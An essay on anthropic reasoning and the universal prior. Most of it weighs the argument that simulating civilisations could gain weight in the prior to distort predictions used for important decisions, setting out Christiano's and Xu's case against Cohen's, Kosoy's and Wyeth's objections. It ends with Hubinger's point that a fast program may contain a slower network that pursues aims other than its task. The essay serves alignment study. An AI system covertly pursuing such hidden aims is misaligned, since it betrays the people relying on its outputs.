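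Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes multiplying a universe's prior weight by the probability that at least one person there has exactly your memories. In a small universe, doubling the number of observers roughly doubles this probability, as under SIA. Once a match is nearly certain, more observers barely change it. Because the factor is a probability, it never exceeds 1, so the sum of the weights stays finite.

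Dorr and Arntzenius object that if you update only on the fact that somebody has your exact memories, evidence becomes useless in very large universes. Suppose one theory implies that 1 in 20 people who measure a certain constant will get 34.31, and another implies that 1 in 1,000 will. If you get 34.31, this should favour the first theory by 50 to 1. But if the universe is vast enough on both theories, somebody with exactly your memories gets 34.31 either way, so the odds don't change. Neal confines most of his discussion to universes too small to contain exact duplicates, but a prior over all computable universes also includes larger ones.

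SSA avoids the infinite sum because it never gives a universe more than its prior weight. *Why Occam's Razor* combines self-sampling with the universal prior and concludes that we should find ourselves in one of the simplest universes that can support self-aware beings. However, under SSA you reason as a random observer within the actual world, and in a multiverse the actual world includes every universe.

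*How to Select Observers* (2020) uses prisoners in cellblocks to show how applying SSA across a multiverse brings back SIA's weights. If half of a prison's 100 cellblocks hold one prisoner each and the other half hold nine each, then 450 of the 500 prisoners live in the larger blocks. A random prisoner therefore has a 90% chance of being in a larger block, although only half the blocks are large. A comment on *sia fears expected infinity* similarly suggests that SIA merges with SSA if all possible observers exist, since the theories T1 and T2 then describe two regions of one multiverse. So people who believe in a multiverse can't avoid the infinite sum just by choosing SSA. They also have to divide each universe's weight among its own inhabitants, or give less weight to inhabitants who are harder to locate.

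### Infinite universes

Under SIA, a single universe with infinitely many observers overwhelms every finite one. Gunter, who prefers SIA to SSA, acknowledges that its users should be certain the universe is infinite, whatever the physical evidence. SIA then gives little help in choosing among infinite universes. Carlsmith imagines that God flips a coin and presses a button once on heads or twice on tails, with each press creating infinitely many copies of you. Both outcomes produce the same infinite number of copies, so it is unclear whether SIA should favor tails.

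SSA also has trouble with infinite universes, because the share n/r becomes infinity divided by infinity. *Is Many Likelier than Few* proposes comparing the density of observers within a horizon instead, so that finite and infinite universes can be compared by the same measure. UDASSA does something similar with coordinates.

Dorr and Arntzenius take limits to handle the problem. For a finite universe, they use a form of SSA in which your probability of having a property is the expected share of all observer-time belonging to people with that property. For an infinite universe, they imagine an endless plain where black and white houses alternate like the squares of a chessboard, with one person born in each. As a circle around any point grows, the share of people inside it who live in black houses approaches 1/2, so your probability of living in one should be 1/2.

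Someone might object that the choice of circles is arbitrary. There are infinitely many houses of each colour, so we could instead list one resident from a black house, then two from white houses, and repeat. The fraction of residents in black houses along this list is 1/3, and other lists give any fraction we like. If every ordering counts equally, we can't define a probability, and we would have to be certain in advance that the number of observers is finite.

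Dorr and Arntzenius answer that some orderings are better than others. The list that gives 1/3 has to jump further and further across the plain to include enough white houses, and is much more complicated to define than a growing circle. People who already prefer simple laws of physics can prefer simple orderings for the same reason. This reply seems reasonable, at least for anyone who accepts a description-length prior.

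According to the theory of eternal inflation, space keeps expanding and forming new regions, infinitely many of which contain life. Calculating what share of observers is of a given kind therefore requires taking a limit, and cosmologists call the choice between ways of doing so the measure problem. Several fairly simple measures give very different shares. Under one of them, the proper time measure, nearly all observers appear so soon after their region forms that the heat kills them almost at once.

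Dorr and Arntzenius recommend a weighted average of the simple measures, with more weight for simpler ones. After updating on our observations, measures that make those observations extremely improbable have almost no weight. If two measures start with equal weight and give our observations probabilities of 10^(−3) and 10^(−50), the second ends up with a share of about 10^(−47). UDASSA also averages over ways of picking out an observer, but it gives each an exact weight of 2^(−L), which depends on the choice of machine. Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that there is a single correct way to measure simplicity, and they do not specify exact weights.

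### A program that runs every program

Schmidhuber's Great Programmer runs all programs in turn on one computer. We can treat that computer as a universe whose own program is D bits long. D should be fairly small, because the program only has to generate and run all the other programs. The computer eventually produces every computable observer, including infinitely many copies of you.

Under SIA, this universe has infinite weight however large D is. Stopping the computer after a fixed number of steps would make the weight finite, but a later stopping point would always give more weight. The same applies to a universe with unlimited resources whose inhabitants build such a computer, even if its laws take thousands of bits more to describe than ours. A universe can therefore gain weight without limit by simulating the whole multiverse, as long as the rule counts observers and applies no penalty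 for locating them.

UDASSA does charge for finding them. A direct explanation of your observations takes H + L bits, for our physics and your location. A program that goes through the computer needs D bits to run it, but must then specify which of the simulated programs is our physics. There are 2^H strings of H bits, so this generally takes about H bits, as many as writing out the physics directly. Finding you within that program's output takes another L bits. The total is

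D + H + L,

and the detour has only 2^(−D) times the weight of the direct explanation.

If the computer spends a share of 2^(−n) of its time on each n-bit program, the H-bit program for our physics gets one step in every 2^H. Identifying one of those steps by its number in the computer's history therefore still takes about H bits more than identifying it by its number in our universe's own history.

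The computer also simulates copies of itself, which simulate further copies. *Summary of UDASSA* holds that even exact copies of an observer add weight, so an endless supply of them might seem to bring back the infinite total. But each further level of simulation adds another D bits to the address. All the levels together add

2^(−D) + 2^(−2D) + 2^(−3D) + ... = 1/(2^D − 1)

times the direct weight. Even if D were only 10 bits, this would be less than a thousandth. It also increases everyone's weight by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the comparison between A and B.

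A more efficient pointer might locate some observers in fewer bits than this calculation allows. But instructions for locating things in the computer's output work like programs for a second universal machine, so by the invariance theorem the savings can increase the weight by at most a constant factor. A larger increase would have to come from simulators who choose whom to simulate instead of running everything.

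## How simulating civilisations gain weight by choosing whom to simulate

In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano considered people who use the universal prior to predict what they will see next. He argued that much of the weight behind their predictions could come from programs in which a civilisation in another universe simulates them for its own purposes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) retells the argument at length. "Malign" refers to the influence such a civilisation could have over people who don't share its values.

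Many readers have found the argument hard to follow. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that it never made sense to them. Christiano later called his post unclear and retold it as a story.

### From a simple universe to your observations

The argument begins with a program that runs a large universe with simple laws for a very long time. Christiano thinks Turing machines with only two to four states can probably run physics rich enough for life. Once life appears, it may spread until it controls most of the universe. This doesn't make the program longer, and a long running time doesn't reduce the program's weight in the universal prior.

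In the story, the inhabitants eventually work out their physics completely and find that a Turing machine with 22 states could run it. They have also simulated an astronomical number of other civilisations, and know that perhaps one in a million of these uses something like a Turing machine to define a universal prior. Any such prior gives a lot of weight to the inhabitants' own universe, because its program is so short.

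If somebody in another universe bases an important decision on the universal prior's predictions, the simulators could influence the decision by influencing those predictions. Xu's example is a decision about which program to write and run next. The simulators could try to get a program written that shares their values, or even one that contains them.

To have any influence, the simulating civilisations must reproduce what the decision maker has already observed, because a program that prints different past observations no longer counts towards the prediction. So they simulate universes that contain decision makers, record what those people observe, and write the records into a part of their own universe that a short output rule would read. (Whether they could find such a part is a separate problem.) If you are one of the people they chose, a program that runs their universe and applies the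 output rule prints your observations.

The simulators could then start to distort the predictions. Xu argues that this doesn't require a longer program than one that is always accurate, because the change follows from what the simulators want and nobody has to write it into the program. A reviewer of Xu's post points out that, given enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable universe, so simulators who keep distorting its predictions will lose their weight. A reply to the review suggests that they could wait for an important decision where nobody can check the prediction in time. This dispute matters to people who rely on the predictions, but simulators who have reproduced your observations accurately so far already count towards the weight of those observations, whatever they do next.

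Most civilisations might have no interest in simulating other universes, and doing so in detail would take a lot of resources. Christiano measures their reluctance in bits. If one civilisation in a thousand would try, specifying a universe where they do takes about ten extra bits. The weights of civilisations with opposing aims add up because they all have to reproduce the same past observations, even though their influences on a decision might cancel out.

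The shortest way to print your observations could involve somebody else's universe, odd as that may seem. Xu compares it to an invented version of Python in which you have to type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times. A program that prints "Hello, world!" then takes 67 characters. But Python also has a command, exec, that runs the text inside quotation marks as a program, so you can put the ordinary program in quotation marks and use 66 characters in total. The command and its punctuation add 44 characters, but typing each letter of "print" once instead of ten times saves 45. In longer programs the saving is much larger, but exec still adds 44 characters.

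### When simulators outweigh the direct explanation

The simulators' universe also carries a fixed penalty in the prior, and choosing whom to simulate must gain enough weight to offset it. Neither Christiano nor Xu writes this comparison as a formula, so the following is a reconstruction.

Let S be the number of bits needed to specify a universe whose inhabitants become simulators, and R the length of the output rule that reads their records. The simulators then have a weight of 2^(−(S + R)), which they divide among everything they reproduce.

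Suppose first that they reproduce everything a direct explanation could read from any universe, in the same proportions. The weights of all direct explanations add up to at most 1, and for simplicity we can treat the total as exactly 1. The simulators then give your observations a weight of

2^(−(S + R)) × 2^(−(H + L)),

which is S + R bits worse than the direct explanation. The computer that runs every program had the same problem, with D bits in place of S + R.

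Now suppose that they reproduce only selected observers, including you, who together have a share 2^(−A) of the direct weight. The simulators' weight is divided among fewer observers, so each gets 2^A times as much, and the weight of your observations becomes

2^(−(S + R + H + L − A)).

Dividing this by the direct weight, 2^(−(H + L)), leaves 2^(A − S − R). The simulators therefore have more weight than the direct explanation only if

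A > S + R.

Suppose there are 1,024 places to read observations from, each with a direct weight of 1/1,024, and the simulators care about four of them, including yours. Those four have 1/256 of the direct weight, so A is 8. If S + R is 6, the simulators have a total weight of 1/64 and give each of the four places a quarter of it, or 1/256, which is four times its direct weight. If S + R is 10, each of the four gets only 1/4,096 from the simulators, so the direct explanation has four times as much weight as the simulation. The other 1,020 places get nothing from the simulators in either case.

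The simulators' program still has to specify which of the four records is yours, which takes H + L − A = 10 − 8 = 2 bits. In general, if they reproduce n observers with equal weight, this takes log2 n bits, and we can also write the condition as

S + R + log2 n < H + L.

In an exchange with the researcher Michael Cohen, Christiano says that the relevant number is the logarithm of how many predictions the simulators want to influence, and that it is awkward to treat such a small number as the difference between two enormous ones. Cohen's own accounting is closer to taking that difference. He adds the bits needed to control the output to the bits needed to specify a camera on Earth, subtracts the bits that selection saves, and notes that the bits for the camera appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

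The condition also agrees with *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), which reduces the question to whether the simulators' laws of physics take more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet. Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument because the simulators have to specify our planet too, but later took it more seriously because simulators who care only about decision makers need no extra bits for most of that pointer. The bits they save are part of A.

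### Xu's estimates

Simulators can concentrate on people whose universal machine happens to give the simulators' universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, which adds 20 to 30 bits to A. He also guesses, conservatively, that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest the simulators, which adds another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40.

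Xu suggests that specifying the simulators' universe and output rule takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written it in 96, 39, 32 and 6 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte version because simulators can concentrate on people whose machine suits them. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square of cells and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one particular cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

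Even with the two selection factors, the simulators are 88 to 98 bits short, so the direct explanation has at least 10^26 times as much weight. Christiano's estimate of S + R is much lower. He thinks it plausible that simulators have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. That would make S + R at most 20 or 30 bits.

| Estimate | S + R | Result if A is 30 to 40 bits |
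|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 20 to 30 bits | Simulators level, or up to 20 bits ahead |
| Xu, shortest | 80 bits | Simulators 40 to 50 bits behind |
| Xu, Game of Life | 128 bits | Simulators 88 to 98 bits behind |
| Xu, longest | 8,000 bits | Simulators nearly 8,000 bits behind |

Xu's least certain figure is probably the starting pattern. Ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and a twelve-cell pattern can copy itself in a variant called HighLife, but nobody has shown that a pattern in an eight-by-eight square can lead to intelligent life. The 6-byte program also depends on an unusually convenient language. With the 32-byte program, the total would be 42 bytes, or 336 bits. Fewer than one in a billion people might use a language as convenient as the 6-byte program's, but then simulators who concentrated on them would also gain more than 30 bits.

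That gain requires simulators to predict which machine people will use. Xu suggests that people could make this prediction harder by choosing the machine based on very precise historical details, since simulating those details might take too much computation.

### What else the selection saves

Xu's two factors compare some users of the universal prior with others, but the direct weight also covers places with nobody in them. Wyeth notes that, under the prior, observations might come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. Simulators who care about decisions skip these places, and this saving also belongs in A.

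The saving could be large. Suppose that the observable universe has 10^20 inhabited planets, a number chosen only for illustration, each with as much surface as Earth. A layer one metre deep over all of them has a volume of 5 × 10^34 cubic metres, out of 4 × 10^80 in the observable universe. If direct explanations find places by coordinates, a civilisation that simulates only this layer saves about 152 bits, which is more than the shortfall in Xu's example. The saving would be larger if inhabited planets were rarer.

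The result is very different if direct explanations search a list of stars. There are about 10^23 stars, so one in a thousand would have an inhabited planet, and simulators would save only 10 bits by skipping the others. Simulators also save the extra code the search needs, because coordinates don't need that code and would otherwise have most of the weight. The simulators' gain from ignoring empty space therefore depends on how much code a direct explanation needs to ignore it.

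The simulators may save even more on the readout. Christiano gives the example of predicting a camera's images. A direct explanation has to specify how the camera works, how it moves and which physical changes in it count as data. The simulators also have to understand the camera, but their program doesn't have to include these details, because they work them out after evolving in their own universe.

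In a review of Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls the readout a bridge rule and considers it the simulators' main advantage. She imagines that seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the one the wizards summoned, rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It then works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would want to simulate such a world and would focus on the most important person in it. The simulation hypothesis therefore explains why the being has that person's point of view, although it explains nothing about the world's laws.

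The same surprise led Carlsmith to ask why, under UDASSA, he isn't a quark. The harder it is to specify a person in the language of physics, the more the simulators can save in description length by specifying people in some other way. Wyeth compares this to the argument for God's existence that you would be unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock unless another thinking being had taken an interest in you. He thinks such arguments get more weight under the universal prior than we would give them because the prior doesn't account for being run on a computer inside the world it is predicting.

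Wyeth isn't sure whether pointing to an inhabited planet takes more bits than specifying the simulators' physics, but he argues that it can't take many more. If intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, anyone who has specified their physics needs few extra bits to specify "intelligence", which makes it easy to point to our planet. So the simulators can't save many more bits than it takes to specify their own physics. To control the prior, they also need a universe that is simple, produces life fairly early, and leaves its inhabitants with the computing power and the desire to influence other universes. He guesses that simulators probably don't control the prior in practice.

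Even so, A is probably well above 40 bits if direct explanations need many bits to find people and read their observations. Nobody has written a readout for a human being, so we can't say whether it would add a hundred bits or a hundred thousand.

### A megabyte of observations

Xu's case doesn't depend on the 30 to 40 bits. Someone who uses the universal prior for an important decision has made observations that imply they are using it, that the decision is important, and which machine they are using. Xu estimates that these observations contain at least a megabyte of information. Any program consistent with them must then be at least a million bytes long, so the 10 to 1,000 bytes needed for the simulators are very small by comparison.

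A commenter objects that simulators are competing with the true explanation of the data, which specifies a universe and where in it to find the data, rather than with a raw list of the data. In an orderly universe, that explanation should be much shorter than the list. Xu replies that by a megabyte he meant the description length of the data after all possible compression. He also doesn't find it helpful to think of simulators as competing with the true explanation, any more than exec competes with an ordinary print command.

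The reply answers the complaint about raw data, but it doesn't help the simulators. If the shortest description of your observations is a megabyte long, no shorter program can print them, including one that goes through simulators. Both S + R + H + L − A and H + L are therefore at least a megabyte, so we can't tell from this minimum which is smaller. A camera that records a million fair coin tosses adds a million bits to both.

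A megabyte, or about eight million bits, would help the simulators if most of it described the three things they select for. Xu guesses that an important decision accounts for about 10 bits and the right machine for 20 to 30, so nearly all the rest would have to come from the fact that somebody is using the universal prior at all. Even if only one person in 10^12 did so, that would add only 40 bits. More likely, most of the megabyte records details and chance events that simulators would have to reproduce as well.

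Another commenter similarly argues that the complexity of Earth and the importance of the decision also appear in the simulators' own list of targets, so only the selection itself gives the simulators an advantage. The commenter adds that even this advantage should disappear as the data get longer, because we will be able to tell which machine is in use. This doesn't seem right for two particular programs, because if both continue to predict the data equally well, new observations leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.

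### Writing the selection into a program

If choosing observers saves so many bits, a program could make the same choice without any simulators. Cohen objects to Christiano's argument on these grounds. He imagines a program that works through all possible programs as the universal prior does, but keeps only the strings that matter to people who are making important decisions. Let C be the number of extra bits needed to write this selection. Your observations then get a weight of

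2^(−(C + H + L − A)).

The gain from selection, A, is the same as before, so the simulators have more weight than this program only if S + R < C. In the earlier example, S + R is 6, so a program that specifies the selection in 5 bits would give your observations twice as much weight as the simulators do.

If writing the selection directly takes less code, the weight stays with programs that run our physics and read your observations where they occur. No outside simulator could then later change what you see, though these programs still give more weight to people who make important decisions.

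We could also count direct selection as another way of searching for an observer. Location cost then includes it, and A can't exceed C, because otherwise the selection would give the people it picks out more weight than the direct explanations already do. A short selection program therefore limits what simulators can gain by ignoring dust clouds and the insides of stars. If a program can pick out important decision makers in 30 extra bits, A is at most 30, even if a calculation from coordinates gives 152.

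The phrase "important decision" is short in English only because the reader already knows what people and decisions are. A program would have to define both, so the selection may be longer than Cohen expects from Christiano's description of it in a few words. Christiano's reply concerns a different part of the program. To select strings from the universal prior, the program has to describe the prior in the language of the machine it runs on, and he argues that even simple interpreters are far longer than the simplest universes that machine can run.

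Cohen answers that simulators face the same overhead. An advanced civilisation can only live in a universe that supports general computation, so simple computations ought to arise in such universes about as easily as life does. He also gave rough estimates, with ranges for where he might end up after an hour's thought:

| What the program needs | Cohen's guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation that emerges | 18 bits | 10 to 50 |
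| Output that doesn't begin before the civilisation is ready | 18 bits | 10 to 30 |
| A civilisation that guesses correctly how the output works | 40 bits | 18 to 150 |
| A decision to output the selected observations | 15 bits | 8 to 35 |
| Total for simulators (S + R) | 91 bits | |
| Direct selection (C) | 30 bits | 18 to 100 |

On these figures, direct selection has 2^61 times as much weight as the simulators. Cohen allowed another five bits for a decision to distort the predictions later. Simulators don't need to make that decision to reproduce what you have seen so far.

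Christiano thinks the comparison overlooks an easier program, one that searches for any pattern simulators could deliberately produce, such as the most common sequence in a universe or a signal in its most energetic events. He thinks it extremely likely that at least one such pattern is easier to specify than an important decision, and a program that searched for it would replace the first three rows of the table. Cohen's first impression was that the two kinds of search differ by only 8 to 15 bits, but he lowered his figure for the third row from 40 bits to 25, which leaves the simulators 46 bits behind. Christiano also pointed out that the 15 bits in the fourth row and the five for later distortion together imply that only one civilisation in a million would try to influence the prior, which he considered surprisingly low but not indefensible.

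Nobody has written either program, so these are guesses about their lengths in an unspecified language. Christiano is right that a civilisation can supply complicated ideas such as importance without making the program longer. But that helps only if a short program can also find what the civilisation has written, and finding it adds more to the program's length than any other item in Cohen's table.

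### Whether we already live in the simplest universe with life

A reader asked Christiano whether we wouldn't expect to be in a simpler universe than ours if one contained intelligent life, since his argument seems to need simulators in such a universe. The reader also doubted that cellular automata such as the Game of Life could produce intelligence more simply than by running a Turing machine that simulates our universe.

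Christiano replied that he doesn't know whether ours is the simplest, but that the argument doesn't depend on it. He had in fact assumed that the simulators' universe is about as complex as our own, in order to make his case harder. The condition A > S + R supports him, because it doesn't require S to be smaller than H. If the two are equal, the second form of the condition reduces to

R + log2 n < L.

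Reading the simulators' output and choosing your record from the n they have written must then take fewer bits than locating you directly.

He also doubts that our universe is the simplest on any machine we are likely to choose. He thinks the shortest programs for universes with life are probably shorter than an interpreter between two programming languages, so each language could have its own simplest universe. Even if our universe were the simplest in the one correct language, simulators elsewhere could still concentrate on people who used a different language.

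The best universe for simulators may not be the simplest, because they need to be able to control the events that an output rule would read. It also may not be where most young civilisations live. Christiano expects most of them to be in universes crowded with life, at least if we weight them by moral worth, but an enormous universe where life is rare may take slightly fewer bits to specify. Its inhabitants might still come to control most of it if they can travel easily. So even if simulators live in a simpler universe, it isn't especially surprising that we live in a different one.

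In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Dai considers simulators whose universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state. They have colonised their universe and run a trillion physical reconstructions of our world. The program for one reconstruction contains the laws, the simulators' starting state and a pointer to the reconstruction. The program for the original contains the same laws, but with our starting state and a pointer to our planet. The simulators' technology develops from their starting state, so it doesn't make the program longer. Dai concludes that each reconstruction has roughly the same weight as the original, so the trillion together outweigh it.

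He adds that this requires civilisations like ours to become simulators fairly often. It also requires each reconstruction to be about as easy to find as the original. If the two universes are the same size and the pointers use coordinates, a trillion copies shorten the pointer by about 40 bits. But simulators who spread the copies through a universe a trillion times larger would gain nothing, because only the density of copies matters.

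A program would still have to find and read the observations of the people in these reconstructions in the ordinary way, so the simulators do not shorten the readout. Simulators who write out the observations themselves could eliminate nearly all of it. Christiano is confident that the output rules a civilisation could control have far more combined weight than the rules that happen to read a particular camera, but Cohen doubts that a universe's inhabitants could ever learn which of its events an output rule reads.

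## How a simulated civilisation could put its output into the prior

A program that runs the Game of Life doesn't predict anything until it has an output rule that determines which events in the grid to write down as symbols and in what order. A simple rule checks one cell every thousand steps and writes 1 if it is alive or 0 if dead. If the cell is alive at step 1,000, dead at step 2,000 and alive at step 3,000, the string begins 101.

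*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mentions other rules for the same grid, such as checking whether a region contains a certain pattern. Output rules can also be much more complicated. One program runs our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, writes 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon could control that very small part of the universal prior.

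### Why the inhabitants can't observe the rule

Cohen imagines a universe simulated on the work tapes of a Turing machine, where the machine does its calculations. The machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape and never reads them back, so the inhabitants have the same experiences whatever rule determines the output, and they could not discover that rule by experiment.

In fact, more than one rule applies. The universal prior includes a program for every combination of a universe and an output rule, so the same inhabitants appear in many programs. If they write their records where several rules would read them, the weights of those rules add up, and R is given by

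2^(−R) = Σ 2^(−|r|), summed over the rules r that would read the records,

where |r| is the length of rule r in bits. Sixteen rules of 10 bits each have a combined weight of 16/1,024, or 1/64, so R is 6.

Christiano thinks that once a civilisation knew its laws of physics and the starting state of its universe, it could list the shortest output rules and write records at the locations those rules specify. If its grid began with a single live cell, that cell's position would be an obvious choice. In a universe more like ours, it might arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, or run experiments at energies that never occur naturally. It would never find out whether any of this had worked, but it would need only a few small regions and could use the rest of its universe as it liked.

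### Guessing an unknown rule

Cohen argues that no amount of intelligence can help the inhabitants guess the rule. He considers a machine with ten internal states and three tape heads, each of which reads a 0 or a 1. This gives 10 × 2^3 = 80 situations, and in each the machine can write 0, 1 or nothing. There are therefore 3^80 possible output rules, and if they are equally likely, identifying one takes about 127 bits. If some are more likely than others, the average number of bits needed is at least the entropy of the distribution, which measures how uncertain the rule is.

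This limit is correct, but R depends on the weight of the rules that the simulators satisfy, so it can be very different from the entropy. Suppose that one rule has a weight of 1/8 and each of 917,504 others has a weight of 2^(−20). The entropy is almost 18 bits, because most of the weight belongs to rules that take 20 bits to identify. But simulators who always write for the first rule get a weight of 1/8, so R is only 3 bits. In Cohen's example, no rule has much more weight than the others, and R is the full 127 bits for simulators who write for a single rule.

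Cohen also points out that for every rule that writes 1 there is an equally likely rule that writes 0 in the same situation. This symmetry doesn't make simulators push a prediction the wrong way as often as the right way, because past observations rule out the programs that flip their bits. Suppose you have seen 0110 and the simulators want you to expect a 1 next, so they write 01101 in a cell. A program that reads live cells as 1 prints 01101, while one that reads them as 0 prints 10010 and is ruled out because it contradicts what you have seen. The simulators lose one bit, but so does a direct explanation, which also has to specify which physical state counts as a 1.

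He has another reason to doubt that the output would come from a simple place. If it did, he argues, a much simpler program could print the same string without a civilisation. Inhabitants who think their universe has a lot of weight should therefore expect the output to depend on the universe's most complicated features, which would be hard to control. This seems right for a place that nobody interferes with. But once simulators write your observations in a cell, its contents are as complicated as your observations, and there may be no simpler program that prints them.

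Cohen later conceded that the inhabitants know slightly more than he had allowed. The output should be fairly simple to describe in terms of their universe, so writing a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere makes that string more likely to appear in the output. He still expects this to give them very little control.

### A camera needs an output rule too

A program that predicts what a camera on Earth records also needs an output rule, and nobody designed the camera to make that rule short. Christiano imagines that our physics turns out to be the Game of Life. A recording on a hard drive would then be a pattern spread over a huge number of cells. The rule would have to follow the drive as it moves with the planet, recognise its magnetised regions and read them in the right order. Simulators could write the same recording in a single cell over successive steps, so that a much shorter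 rule could read it.

For the sake of argument, Christiano supposes that a fraction 2^(−1000) of all output rules read a particular camera, while 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe. If simulators control those events and their universe is as complex as ours, they have 2^400 times the weight of the direct explanation. They therefore outweigh it unless they divide their weight among more than 2^400 observers.

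Simulators could also repeat a recording in many places. As with copies of an observer, this helps only if it increases the share of places that contain the recording. In an infinite grid, some places must have shorter addresses than others, so they would do better to write near a landmark, such as the region that held the first live cells.

Christiano admits that the camera has two advantages. It exists earlier in history, and less is going on around it, so a rule that searches for interesting structures has fewer to choose from. He thinks both effects are tiny but gives no figures.

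Neither argument settles how large R is. Cohen would have to show that the rules a civilisation can control have little combined weight, but his example only assumes that all rules are equally likely. The example also leaves out the camera, since reading one would require many more internal states. Christiano would have to show that a universe with a short program contains life, and that its inhabitants can control a place in it that a short rule reads. His fractions are invented, and he assumes that the inhabitants can discover the exact starting state of their universe.

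Christiano is probably right that a record is easier to read if somebody has tried to make it easy. But this only shows that R is smaller than it would be for a camera that nobody designed for the purpose. The description also has to be long enough to specify the simulators' universe and to pick out your record from all the others.

### Channels that start too early or run too fast

The shortest output rules start reading at step 0. By the time life appears, they have already printed a long string that nobody controlled. That string almost certainly won't match your observations, so the program is ruled out before any simulators can use it. Other rules read places too far away for the inhabitants ever to reach, as most of our universe is for us.

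Christiano points out that direct explanations have the same difficulty. A program that predicts what you type next must also specify a starting time later than the Big Bang. Simulators may even have an advantage, because they can choose a starting time that is easy to specify. Picking out one particular second in our universe's history takes about 59 bits, whereas simulators could prepare their records for step 10^100, a number that takes very little code to write. They need only one such step that falls after they are ready and before their universe becomes unusable.

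*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* credits the researcher Abram Demski with the worry that very late times may take too many bits to specify. This is true of most late times, though not of round numbers like 10^100. A rule could instead wait for intelligent life to appear, but the rule would have to define intelligence, and a program could use that definition to find you directly.

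Speed is a separate problem. If a rule reads a cell at every step, simulators have no time to work out the next symbol between readings. They could compute the symbols in advance and write them to the cell later. But a cell's next state depends on its neighbours, and it may be impossible to build a machine that makes a cell follow any chosen sequence at every step. Xu accepts that physics may make some channels impossible to control, and expects simulators to use the simplest one they can control. Reading less often doesn't make a rule much longer. An arbitrary interval of about a thousand steps takes roughly 10 bits to specify, and a round number may take fewer.

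### Whether the simulations are worth the cost

Simulating other universes takes computing power that a civilisation could use for things it values more. Xu replies that the amount needed is largely fixed, while the results could influence a great many universes. Some civilisations may also have so much computing power that the work would take only a small share of it.

Christiano adds that a civilisation could decide at random whether to try. If it tries with 1% probability, its expected use of resources falls by 99% and its weight falls by about 7 bits. Cohen compares this to refusing to pay $100 for a pair of shoes but paying $1 for a 1% chance of getting them, which is no better a bargain.

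The comparison is unfair because influence isn't proportional to weight. Suppose that simulators who always tried would have 1,000 times the weight of the direct explanation, or 99.9% of the total. If they try half the time, they have 500 times its weight, or 99.8%. If they try 1% of the time, they have ten times its weight, or about 91%. Simulators can therefore get most of the influence with a hundredth of the resources, but only if always trying would give them far more weight than every competing explanation.

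Cohen also thinks that inhabitants who believe somebody is running their universe to make predictions should be reluctant to interfere with its output. The output has presumably been right so far, and whoever is running the universe may stop once it is wrong. Christiano answers that nobody has to run the universe. People may only reason about what the universal prior contains, in which case a wrong prediction would not end the inhabitants' lives. He grants that the inhabitants would then have no reason to interfere unless their decisions affect what those people conclude.

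No program can compute the exact universal prior, so no program can fully simulate a history in which people use it. Simulators could still reproduce everything observed before somebody first consults the prior. To continue, they would have to guess the answer, and each bit they can't predict would add one bit to the length of the explanation that involves them. A direct explanation would have to include the same bits, so this doesn't favour either explanation.

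### Rival simulators

Different civilisations may want opposite decisions. If each expects the others to cancel its influence, none has a reason to try. Xu replies that one civilisation may have far more weight than the rest, since a program only 10 bits shorter has about a thousand times the weight. Civilisations with different values may also care about different decisions.

Even a hundred equally matched civilisations could avoid cancelling each other out. Xu suggests that each could try with a probability of 1%, so that each gets a hundredth of the available influence on average. This requires some coordination. If they decide independently, the chance that exactly one of them tries is

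100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99 ≈ 0.37.

Without an agreement, either no civilisation tries to influence the prior, or several do and may work against each other. They would do better if they agreed to share the influence, but they can't communicate, so each would have to work out what the others would accept. Xu suggests they might manage this through acausal trade, in which each party keeps its side of a bargain because it predicts that the others will do the same. Wyeth doubts this would be easy. The civilisations live in computable universes and can't calculate the universal prior, so they may find it hard to reason about each other.

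A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that you can't infer anything about what the simulators want from being in a simulation, since a large enough multiverse contains simulators with every possible aim. Wyeth replies that their aims may still have something in common, and that if only one universe had suitable simulators, the prior would favour its inhabitants' aims. The simulators' aims matter for working out how they would change a prediction, but matter less for the weight of your past observations, which all simulators have to reproduce.

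### A penalty on running time

The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run, which gives a civilisation time to evolve, take over its universe and simulate others at no extra cost. The speed prior removes this allowance. A program of n bits that runs for t steps has a weight of roughly

2^(−n)/t = 2^(−(n + log2 t)),

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. If the simulators' program takes T_s steps and the direct explanation takes T_d, the simulators have more weight only if

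S + R + log2 n + log2 T_s < H + L + log2 T_d,

where n is now the number of observers they reproduce. A program that takes a million times as long as the direct explanation therefore has to be about 20 bits shorter to match it.

However, the direct explanation is also very slow, because it calculates the history of a whole universe to print what one person sees. Xu isn't convinced that a time penalty hurts simulators more, and thinks that a universe whose inhabitants develop quickly could still dominate the prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that a limit on running time would usually rule out our own universe.

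Under the speed prior, the programs with the most weight might be approximations that predict your observations without calculating a universe in full. They could be useful for prediction, but they wouldn't tell us whether we live in universe A or universe B. The speed prior reduces the weight of simulators partly by penalising long calculations, which also penalises the direct explanations that simulators compete with.

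It may not keep out programs with aims of their own, either. Xu describes an argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain a slower one. For example, a program might search for a neural network that classifies images and then use the network it finds. Finding a faster network could take more time than using it would save, so the fastest program overall may use a slower network. That network could spend some of its extra time pursuing an aim other than accurate classification.

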